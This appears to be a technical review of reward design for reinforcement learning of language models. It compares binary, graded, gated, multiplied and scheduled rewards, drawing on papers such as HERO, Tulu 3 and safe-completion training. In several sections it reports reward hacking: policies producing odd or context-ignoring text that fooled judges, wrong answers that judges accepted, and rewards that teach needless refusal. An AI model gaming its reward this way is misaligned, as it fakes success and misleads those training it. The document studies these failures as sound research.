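In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used binary labels, each attached to a specific principle such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability". They argue that people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale, and that they disagree more when rating narrow qualities. For example, judging whether an answer is concise is easier than judging whether it is concise or very concise.

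A thumbs down doesn't show whether the answer was wrong, rude or too long. Wang and colleagues started from written comments on about 41,000 pairs of answers and had a language model extract principles from them, with a yes or no for whether the answer met each one. They discarded the 13.8% of principles that an answer met only partially, because words like "slightly" mean different things to different people. They then kept only the principles that all of an answer's annotators had commented on in similar terms. This left about 100,000 of the 1.2 million extracted principles.

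Their reward models outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on the same prompts and answers. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binary labels, because the method also specifies the reason for each judgement, rates answers one at a time instead of in pairs, and filters the data heavily. Binary labels also don't guarantee a binary reward, because a model trained on them can still return a probability of "yes", which may differ slightly between two answers that both deserve a "yes".

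### Are coarse rewards harder to hack?

These results suggest a general argument for coarse rewards. A policy hacks a graded reward by accumulating small score increases unrelated to quality, and rounding removes the reward for those increases. The argument is partly right, but each step depends on conditions that may not hold.

Rounding removes a small score increase only for answers that stay within the same level. Suppose the scores of a policy's answers have a standard deviation of 1, and a stylistic trick adds 0.1 to any answer's score. If the pass mark equals the average score, the trick raises the pass rate from 50% to 54%, so training still encourages it. If the average is 3 points above the pass mark, the trick raises the pass rate only from 99.87% to 99.90%. A threshold gives little protection until nearly all the answers pass or nearly all fail, and by then the policy also learns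 little about quality from the reward. Clustering reduces this problem by looking for boundaries that don't separate similar scores, but when scores are spread continuously over a wide range, some similar scores have to be separated.

The argument also assumes that an answer in the top level has nothing more to gain. This is true of fixed levels, such as beating a reference answer or not, but not of reward clustering, which ranks the answers in each group against one another. If the policy's scores all rose by 20 points, the clusters and their ranks would stay the same, and an answer that scored another 20 points higher would still earn a higher rank. Clustering gives no reward for gains smaller than $\Delta$, but it sets no ceiling above which higher scores stop being rewarded. PAR has a ceiling but no levels, while a pass/fail reward with a fixed standard has both.

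Neither protection helps if an answer can reach the top level without doing the task. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with another part of their companion model's reward, which was 1 if a judge rated a reply as more likely to come from a person than a machine and 0 otherwise. At first the judge was a general-purpose language model, and the reward kept rising while the policy wrote strange text that the judge classified as human. The team collected these replies, which people could easily recognise as unnatural, and three leading models classified only 12.5% to 32.3% of them correctly.

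The team then trained their own judge, which read each reply without the conversation before it. It was right about 91% of the time on both ordinary examples and the strange replies. But the policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation, and these still received the full reward. Only a judge that also read the conversation was usable for training. In both failures, the test checked for a sign of success that the policy could produce without succeeding, so adding or removing levels would not have fixed either test. Ackermann and colleagues saw the same problem in mathematics, where a small model learned to write wrong answers that a judge accepted.

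With a pass/fail reward and an active KL penalty, the best attainable policy keeps the reference model's ratio of exploits to honest answers that pass. This limits use of the exploit only if honest answers pass fairly often. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers use an exploit that always passes, and only 0.5% of the honest answers pass. A policy that learned to pass every time at that ratio would use the exploit about two-thirds of the time.

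## Combining a pass/fail check with a graded score

A pass/fail check gives a clear solution and a muddled one the same score if both pass, and a reward model may score a well-written wrong answer above a clumsy correct one. Hybrid rewards use both, and how they combine the two determines whether each makes up for the other's weakness or the hybrid has both weaknesses.

Suppose a policy writes two answers to a mathematics problem. Answer A is correct but clumsily written, so it passes the check and gets 0.2 from the reward model. Answer B is wrong but well written, so it fails the check and gets 0.9 from the reward model.

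| Combination | Rule in this example | A | B | Can a high score make up for a failed check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.3 × check + 0.7 × score | 0.44 | 0.63 | Yes, at a fixed rate |
| Gate | Fails get 0 to 0.2, passes 0.8 to 1, by score | 0.84 | 0.18 | No, the score only ranks answers with the same verdict |
| Switch | Check on checkable prompts, score on all others | 1 or 0.2 | 0 or 0.9 | Not on checkable prompts, and elsewhere there is no check |
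| Product | check × score | 0.20 | 0 | No, and all failing answers tie at 0 |

In a GRPO group of just these two answers, the one with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference. With these weights, the summed reward would therefore train the policy towards the wrong answer as strongly as if the difference were large.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum lets a policy trade correctness for score at a fixed rate. In the example, B wins whenever the check carries less than about 41% of the weight. If the score stays between 0 and 1 and the check carries more than half the weight, no wrong answer can beat a correct one, and the sum has become a gate. A raw Bradley-Terry score has no maximum, so no fixed weight on the check gives that guarantee. (Some developers also change the weights as training proceeds.)

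When a reward has several graded terms, a policy has more ways to make up for a wrong answer. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward added the F1 score of the answer to a bonus for words found in the retrieved text, then subtracted penalties for extra searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while exact matches on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The size of the drop is uncertain because many of Verma's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset. Training later collapsed, and it collapsed again even after Verma doubled the maximum answer length.

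Verma's remedy was to make the extra terms depend on correctness:

$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times(\text{bonus}-\text{penalties}).$$

The extra terms have a weight of 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when it is 0.5, and 0.73 when it is 1. Verma judged the plain sum worse than this version, and training on F1 alone, which collapsed by about step 600, worse still.

The formula also removes the penalties from wrong answers, a side effect Verma doesn't discuss. A policy that is going to be wrong anyway can therefore repeat its searches without penalty. The real advantage of a smooth gate over a 0-or-1 gate is that a nearly correct answer still gets some credit for good searching. Verma argues for the smooth gate because it keeps the reward differentiable, but a policy gradient never differentiates the reward. If F1 is close to 0 for almost every answer, as Verma acknowledges, the extra terms hardly ever count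 and the reward is sparse again.

#### Adding a general preference score

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, tested a simple sum of the two rewards. It used PPO to train a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward of 10 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A second set of runs added the score of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the dataset of chatbot preferences. Both sets were run at six strengths of the KL penalty, from 0.1 to 0.001. The pass/fail reward alone did better on GSM8K, and the sum gave noisier results, especially on the average across all the paper's benchmarks.

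It isn't clear that wrong answers outscored correct ones. If the researchers added the graded score without rescaling it, a wrong answer would have needed a graded score more than 10 points higher to beat a correct one. The score could still have done harm by ranking answers with the same verdict, since a model of chat preferences may be a poor guide to which of two wrong derivations is closer to being right. The starting model had also already been trained on preference data, so the score had less to add.

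Dropping the score in reinforcement learning didn't undo that earlier preference training. In the final 8-billion-parameter model, pass/fail rewards raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, rose from 33.5% to 34.5%. The average over six safety tests fell from 87.2% to 85.5%. The reward model was still useful as the starting point for PPO's critic, where it gave better results than the language model did.

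### A gate for mathematics

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, designed a gate called HERO. A verifier first splits the answers in a rollout group into passes and fails, and a reward model then ranks the answers within each part. Let $r$ be an answer's score from the reward model, and let $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest scores among the answers in the group with the same verdict. The reward is

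$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the answer fails,}\\ (1-\beta)+2\beta u & \text{if it passes,}\end{cases}\qquad u=\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}+\epsilon}.$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the widths of the two bands, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.05, failing answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. If the passing answers in a group score 2 and 6 and the failing ones score 1, 4 and 9, the failing answer that scored 9 gets 0.05 and the passing answer that scored 2 gets 0.95. The bands don't overlap as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is less than 1.

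HERO also multiplies every reward in a group by a shared weight. The weight ranges from 0.4 to 3 and is larger when the reward model's scores for that prompt vary more than usual. Tao and colleagues intend this to focus training on difficult prompts.

#### Results

In the main experiment, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The graded scores came from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model built for mathematics. They prepared three training sets of 2,000 problems each, one with easy-to-verify problems, one with hard-to-verify problems, and one with half of each. They then tested every model on four benchmarks with checkable answers and on two whose answers a program can't reliably check. For those two, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference.

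| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Checkable | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Checkable | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Checkable | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

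Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the checkable tests and 47.1% on the others. HERO came first in all six rows, but its lead over the better alternative ranged from 1.7 to 9.2 points. Tao and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper that a verifier rarely passes anything on hard-to-verify problems, so the signal is weaker and the gains must be smaller.

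Their second model, OctoThinker-8B, doesn't fit that explanation. It was a weaker starting model, and HERO's lead on the checkable tests was 2.0 points after training on easy-to-verify problems and 5.6 after training on hard-to-verify ones. The label "hard to verify" may also be misleading. Tao and colleagues generated a solution to each problem and put the problem in this set if the verifier rejected the answer. This filter can't separate correct answers in an awkward format from wrong answers, so many of these problems may have been hard to solve rather than hard to verify.

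The comparison with the reward model alone depends heavily on when training stops. In a separate set of training curves, a policy was trained on hard-to-verify problems with only the reward model's score. Its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in 100 steps, but its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. The results table lists 79.6% for this setup, presumably from an earlier checkpoint. Training with the reward model alone on easy-to-verify problems caused no such collapse.

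#### Where the gain comes from

Tao and colleagues then tested HERO with parts removed, always training on the easy-to-verify problems. The hard-to-verify figure in these tests comes only from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of 250 problems on which the full method scored 73.2%.

| Answers that get graded scores | Checkable tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Passing answers only | 60.3% | 65.2% |
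| Failing answers only | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Both | 62.0% | 73.2% |

Grading the failing answers helped more than grading the passing ones. For programming problems, however, Li and colleagues found that ranking failed programs by tests passed gave the policy almost no information about how to reach a correct one. The source of the ranking may explain the difference. A count of passed tests can favour a program whose approach cannot lead to a correct solution, whereas AceMath's scores come from a model trained to distinguish good mathematical solutions from bad ones. In groups with both passing and failing answers, that model ranked a random passing answer above a random failing one 79% of the time on average, with a median of 92% across groups, but it did little better than guessing in 13.7% of them.

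With easy-to-verify problems, widening the bands from 0.05 to 0.1 and then 0.2 lowered accuracy on the checkable tests from 62.0% to 60.3% and then 59.4%. With mixed training problems, a width of 0.1 worked best. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one changed the results only slightly, to 62.8% on the checkable tests and 71.4% on HardVerify-Math.

An appendix compares HERO with weighted sums of the same two signals:

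| Reward | Checkable tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Sum, 10% weight on the verifier | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Sum, 50% | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Sum, 90% | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| Verifier alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that naive mixing destabilises training, but their figures support a milder claim, that the best sum beat the verifier alone by only 0.4 points on each test. Oddly, the sum with 90% of its weight on the verifier did worse than both the even sum and the verifier alone, which suggests that differences of two or three points can arise by chance. Tao and colleagues also don't report how they scaled the reward model's scores before adding them. If they used raw scores, which can differ by many points, then even with a 90% weight on the verifier, a wrong answer would outscore a correct one whenever the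 reward model rated it more than 9 points higher. Squeezing the reward model's scores into a narrow range would have made the comparison fairer.

A better pass/fail check can provide part of HERO's benefit without a graded score. Replacing the rule-based verifier with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised accuracy on the two hard-to-verify tests from 57.1% to 62.5%, compared with 66.3% for HERO. The change made no difference on the checkable tests.

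#### What standardising does to the bands

The narrow bands are supposed to keep the verifier in charge, with the reward model in a supporting role. That works in a group with both passes and fails. In a group where every answer fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo it. Suppose the eight scores in a group, or the four with each verdict, are evenly spaced. The advantages with band widths of 0.05 are then:

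| Group of eight | Answer | Pass/fail reward | HERO, dividing | HERO, not dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Highest score | 0 | +1.53 | +0.05 |
| All wrong | Lowest score | 0 | −1.53 | −0.05 |
| Four right | Right, highest score | +1.00 | +1.10 | +0.55 |
| Four right | Wrong, highest score | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| All right | Lowest score | 0 | −1.53 | −0.05 |

(The pass/fail column also divides by the standard deviation.) With this division, GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring answer in an all-wrong group more strongly than a correct answer in a half-right group. The band's width makes no difference, because when every answer has the same verdict, HERO's rescaling only shifts and multiplies the scores, and GRPO's normalization cancels both operations. These groups therefore get exactly the advantages they would get from the reward model alone, and the verifier provides no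 protection. In an all-right group, the division strongly penalizes some correct answers for scoring slightly lower than the others.

Wrong answers that get high scores may have little mathematical merit. *VeriGate* (2026) examined wrong solutions that got high marks from a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. The words that distinguished them from low-scoring wrong solutions were mostly stylistic and structural.

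The shared weight raises a similar doubt. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the weight cancels, just as the factor for rubric size did in Ahmadi and colleagues' experiment. But adding the weight raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the checkable tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math. If the weight cancels, these gains must be due to chance. They could be, because 3.8 points on HardVerify-Math is only about ten problems, and the reported averages are over repeated samples from a trained model, not repeated training runs.

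Tao and colleagues say they use GRPO but don't give their formula for the advantage, so neither doubt can be settled. If the formula omits the division, the bands stay narrow and the weight works as described. If it includes the division, the policy learns only from the reward model when every answer in a group is wrong, and the weight works only if the code applies it after computing the advantages. The heading of the relevant passage does refer to reweighting advantages, but the equation multiplies rewards.

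#### Correct answers that the verifier misses

Tao and colleagues present HERO partly as a remedy for strict verifiers. They collected 750 answers to the HardVerify-Math problems and measured each checker's recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) and precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct).

| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based checker | 10.1% | 97.5% |
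| math_verify, library version | 38.6% | 96.1% |
| math_verify, version in the verl training software | 68.4% | 100% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 67.7% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 78.5% |

The rule-based checkers rejected correct answers because of trivial differences, such as several solutions listed in separate boxes or in a different order. At a low threshold, the reward model accepted far more correct answers, but also 46% of the wrong ones.

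A gate barely helps a rejected correct answer when another answer in the group passes. The rejected answer gets at most 0.05, and in the half-right group above its advantage improves only from −1.00 to −0.90, so training still makes it less probable. Training makes it substantially more probable only when every answer in the group fails and the reward model ranks it near the top. Enlarging the band is useful in that case because it gives the correct answer a full-sized update. The same step is harmful when all the answers are wrong, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

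More accurate checking avoids the problem. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a later open recipe, reports that model-based verifiers beat a rule-based one by an average of 2.0% on science and mathematics tasks over 450 training steps.

### Switching between two scores

A switch uses one score and ignores the other. Meta used one in 2023 to train Llama 2, which had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each returning a number between 0 and 1. The combined reward was

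$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is marked as risky or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y)<0.15,\\ R_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta then applied the inverse of the sigmoid, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, and standardised the result before subtracting the KL penalty.

On a risky prompt, this rule doesn't count helpfulness at all, so a more helpful answer can't make up for a slightly lower safety score. Suppose a bare refusal has a safety score of 0.99 and a careful, informative answer has 0.95. The inverse sigmoid turns these into 4.6 and 2.9, so the refusal gets a clearly higher reward, even if most people would regard both as safe. This can teach a model to refuse more than it needs to.

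On ordinary prompts, the rule rewards some answers by their safety score and others by their helpfulness score, which can produce odd rankings. A harmful answer with a safety score of 0.10 gets a reward of 0.10, while a harmless but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05, so the harmful answer ranks higher. The reward also jumps at the safety threshold. If an answer's helpfulness score is 0.8, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 raises its reward from 0.14 to 0.8, and further gains in safety don't change the reward.

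Choosing the type of reward from the prompt alone avoids these comparisons. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a verifier for each checkable task and, for other tasks, a reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference. An algorithm such as GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so it never compares scores from the two scales. The drawback is that nothing rewards clear writing on the mathematics prompts, and nothing checks the facts on the others. Any improvement in either has to carry over from training on the other kind of task.

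The recipe also makes some graded judgements binary. When training agents, its developers found that the judge's intermediate verdicts often disagreed with experts' preferences, so they mapped the verdicts onto two values. They report clearer signals and faster learning.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

Multiplying a graded score by a binary check keeps the score for answers that pass and gives all failing answers the same reward of 0. When both factors are graded, as in the safety training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, the product allows more trade-offs between them.

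Earlier OpenAI models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this makes behaviour depend too much on wording. They asked an earlier model, o3, for technical details on setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when the request opened with how to light the charge, although the information requested was the same.

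Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, with 0 for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's content policy and intermediate values for borderline ones. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

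$$r=h\cdot s.$$

The scores below are invented to show how the product ranks five answers to a risky question, compared with a simple average.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| General overview without dangerous detail | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
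| Detailed answer, borderline violation | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Detailed answer, severe violation | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The average rewards a severe violation almost as much as a bare refusal. The product gives the violation zero, however helpful it is, and gives the refusal very little. But the product also lets helpfulness offset small violations, so the borderline answer scores higher than the safe overview. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, but a product guarantees that only if every real violation scores close to 0. A gate that scored every violation below every safe answer would be stricter, but it would depend on an exact boundary between safe and unsafe answers, and they wanted to avoid that kind of brittleness.

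#### The controlled comparison

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues gave two versions of a model similar to o4-mini different safety training, one refusal training and the other safe-completion training, but otherwise the same training. Human reviewers compared the two models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from a random selection of 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

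| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% |
| Average safety, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% |

The share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion model when they weighed helpfulness and safety together. The gain in helpfulness was much larger than the gain in safety.

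An automatic grader gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts. Safety improved mainly on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It stayed about the same on malicious requests overall, with a small decline on those about illicit activity, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to less serious violations. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. This rise is partly due to the scale itself, which scores a bare refusal at 1 and gives higher marks for safety advice and alternatives, which the new reward also encourages. The human result is stronger evidence because reviewers used their own judgement of what was helpful.

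Unsafe answers also became less harmful. A grader without access to the policy rated the severity of each unsafe answer, and in the controlled pair the ratings shifted from moderate and high towards low and negligible. In a separate comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so this difference can't be attributed to the reward alone. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training left safety on the biological prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

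Even the controlled pair doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the rewards. Safe-completion training also changed the example answers that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, teaching it to choose between a direct answer, a limited one and a refusal with alternatives. A model trained on those examples with a sum or a gate might have improved as much, but Yuan and colleagues didn't train one. Models can also become safer and more informative without giving up the decision to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests the model refuses, only what it writes after refusing. The paper describes a wider move in safety research from bare refusals to explanations and alternatives.

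## Changing the reward's shape during training

Some developers change the reward as training proceeds. They start with a graded reward, so that early attempts can earn partial credit, and end with a binary one, so that only success counts. *AtomicRL* (2026), which trains robots on long tasks, makes the usual argument that detailed rewards speed up learning while the success rate is low, but later dilute the reward for finishing the task and draw the policy towards local gains.

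Some researchers favour the reverse order. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on robot-arm and navigation tasks with a sparse reward first and a detailed one later. They modelled this on toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue goals, and they report better performance from less experience. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2024), attributes the benefit to a smoother learning landscape with shallower local minima.

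That argument applies poorly to GRPO, because a model that never succeeds would learn nothing from the sparse phase. The case for starting with a binary check is stronger when the model already passes often. The check can raise the pass rate until all the answers in most groups receive the same reward, and a graded score can then separate good correct answers from poor ones.

### The linear schedule

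Most schedules shift the weight from one reward to the other in a straight line. If the transition runs from training step $T_s$ to step $T_e$, the reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t=w_t\,R_{\text{binary}}+(1-w_t)\,R_{\text{graded}},\qquad w_t=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_s,\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_s}{T_e-T_s} & T_s\le t<T_e,\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_e.\end{cases}$$

Swapping the two weights gives the reverse order.

With GRPO, the transition is less gradual than the formula suggests. The table shows advantages in two groups of eight answers. One group has one correct answer and seven wrong ones with partial marks of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. In the other, a wrong answer with a mark of 0 replaces the correct one.

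| Weight on the binary reward | Correct answer | Best wrong answer, same group | Best answer in the all-wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.08 | +0.80 | +1.78 |
| 0.5 | +2.51 | +0.21 | +1.78 |
| 0.99 | +2.65 | −0.37 | +1.78 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 |

Partial credit fades smoothly when one answer is correct. When all the answers are wrong, the schedule only multiplies their partial marks by a constant, and GRPO's normalization cancels that constant. Partial credit on these prompts therefore keeps its full strength until the end of the transition, then disappears all at once.

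### Both orders on school mathematics

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared both orders against two fixed rewards. Sahoo trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Each run used GRPO for 200 steps on 1,000 GSM8K problems, with four answers per prompt and the same random seed. The schedules moved from one reward to the other between steps 50 and 150. Sahoo then tested each model on 100 held-out problems.

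The "hard" reward gives 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0.2 for using the required layout, with the total capped at 1. Strictly speaking it isn't binary, because a wrong answer in the right layout earns 0.2. The continuous reward adds four components:

| Component | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.40 | A final number close to the right one, or of similar size |
| Perplexity | 0.25 | Wording that a language model finds predictable |
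| Reasoning style | 0.20 | About 100 words, with step words such as "first" and mathematical symbols |
| Consistency | 0.15 | A final answer that matches the last number in the reasoning |

A wrong answer can earn nearly all of the last three components if it is fluent, orderly and consistent. Even the correctness component barely separates a nearly right answer from a right one. If the right answer is 72, an answer of 70 gets 98% of the correctness credit and loses only 0.008 of the total reward. The style component gives full credit for three step words. If the credit rises evenly up to that number, one extra "first" or "then" adds 0.02, which is more than enough to raise the wrong answer's reward above the right one's. Sahoo notes that such features are easy to game, and that the model quickly maximised easy components such as perplexity while struggling to improve correctness.

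| Reward | Test accuracy | Stability measure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40% | 0.862 | 0.287 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.911 | 0.589 |
| Continuous, then binary | 33% | 0.755 | 0.588 |
| Binary, then continuous | 33% | 0.904 | 0.589 |

Sahoo's results don't support the abstract's claim that the hybrids improved convergence speed and training stability over both the binary and continuous rewards. The binary reward gave the highest accuracy, the continuous-to-binary schedule was the least stable, and the other schedule was slightly less stable than the continuous reward.

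The claim about convergence is based on when each run first reached its highest training accuracy. The binary reward run did so at step 5 and the other three at step 4, so the hybrids only tied with the continuous reward. Their one-step lead over the binary reward also means little. The training accuracies Sahoo lists are all multiples of one eighth, so each probably comes from about eight answers, and an early peak may be due to chance.

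#### How much could be chance

With 100 test problems, chance alone can produce sizeable gaps. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{100}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}.$$

The standard error of the difference between 40% and 28% is 6.6 points, so the 12-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. The 7-point gap between the binary reward and either hybrid is about 1.0 standard error, and the 5-point gap between the hybrids and the continuous reward is about 0.8. A 7-point gap would need roughly 380 test problems to reach two standard errors. All four models answered the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison could be more sensitive, but Sahoo reports only the totals. None of these figures includes the variation between training runs, which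 can't be measured with one seed.

Sahoo reports significance tests with very large values, such as $t=-28.63$ for binary against continuous rewards. These tests can't be comparing accuracy, because the binary reward had the higher accuracy and $t$ would then be positive. They appear to compare the rewards themselves, and the values imply about 2,500 rewards per run, so the tests confirm only that different scoring formulas gave different scores.

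#### Why the stability measure can't compare rewards

Sahoo defines stability as

$$\frac{1}{1+\operatorname{Var}(R)},$$

where $R$ is the reward. This depends on the range of the reward as well as on the training. If half the answers get 0 and half get 1, the variance is 0.25 and the stability is 0.80. If a pass is worth 0.5 instead, the variance is 0.0625 and the stability rises to 0.94, although GRPO would train the model identically. A policy that failed every time would have a perfect stability of 1. The continuous reward gives most answers credit for fluency and style, which keeps its scores close together and makes it look stable.

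The lowest stability in the table, 0.755, is also impossible for the rewards Sahoo describes. It implies a variance of 0.32, but Sahoo clips the hybrid reward to between 0 and 1, and no quantity in that range can have a variance above 0.25.

#### Did the schedules run as described?

The appendix lists two answers per prompt and a transition between steps 3 and 7, while the main text lists four answers and a transition between steps 50 and 150. With two answers, GRPO discards the size of the gap between their rewards, so a graded reward loses most of its extra detail.

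The continuous-to-binary run's reported average reward is 0.588, almost identical to the continuous run's, which doesn't fit either description of the schedule. The transition described in the text should give an average near 0.44, halfway between those of the two fixed rewards. The transition described in the appendix would make the run binary for almost its whole length, so the average should be about 0.29. Sahoo may have logged the continuous reward throughout, or the schedule may not have taken effect.

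The appendix also limits test answers to 200 tokens, which could have cut off longer solutions before the final number. There is no test score for the untrained model, so it isn't clear that any of the four rewards improved it. The experiment gives reasonable evidence against this particular continuous reward, but very little about schedules.

### Partial credit as a warm-up for code

Sahoo's graded reward measured fluency and style as well as progress. Li and colleagues tested a schedule with a more relevant graded reward, the share of unit tests passed. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on this partial credit for the first 256 of 768 steps, then switched abruptly to the binary reward.

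| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary throughout | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Partial credit throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Partial credit, then binary | 40.6% | 57.8% |

The switch avoided the lower pass@16 seen with partial credit throughout training, but did no better than binary rewards from the start. The 0.2-point difference in pass@16 amounts to less than one of the 403 test problems. A warm-up could help little here because the model could already solve most of the training problems.

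In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that the model could not solve. They invented a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given colour sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

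Training on the binary reward made no progress. With partial credit for tests passed, performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then switched a model warmed up on partial credit to the binary reward. For about 450 steps it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, eventually reaching nearly 100%.

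The rarity of correct programs helps explain the long wait. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 answers each, or 768 answers. At a success rate of 0.01%, a correct program appears about once in 13 steps, while at 0.5% there are about four per step. GRPO gives a lone success in a group a large advantage, so each one has a strong effect. The warm-up therefore only had to make occasional successes likely enough for the binary reward to reinforce them, without teaching the solution itself. The puzzles also share a strategy, so a success on one probably helps with the others. Contest problems, such as those Li and colleagues used, have less in common.

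The warm-up failed on a harder family of puzzles: partial credit rose modestly, but the model never produced a complete solution. Training on easier, related puzzles sometimes worked instead. Practice with puzzles about matching colour patterns led to success on the original family, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not.

A stronger model can also do the early exploring. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) first trains a larger teacher on a sparse reward, then uses the teacher's probabilities as a detailed signal for a smaller student, and finally trains the student on the sparse reward. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the last stage raised the student's score on MATH from 75.4% to 78.5%. Using a teacher that had not first trained on the sparse reward worked no better than training the student directly.

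### Repeated runs on travel planning

The best evidence on variation between runs comes from *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which trained each model five times per reward. In its benchmark, TravelPlanner, a model plans a trip using search tools. A plan passes only if it meets the user's constraints, such as a budget, and common-sense rules, such as not repeating restaurants.

Their dense reward is the sum of the share of rules met in each of these two categories, one point for each category met in full, and one point for passing overall. A category-level reward omits the shares, and the binary reward keeps only the point for passing overall. A perfect plan gets the highest score under all three, so they differ only in how they rank imperfect plans. The schedule went from the dense reward to the category-level reward, then to the binary one. The table gives the percentage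 of test plans that passed after 500 steps, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9 ± 4.3 | 42.3 ± 8.0 |
| Category-level | 13.3 ± 23.2 | 44.1 ± 9.4 |
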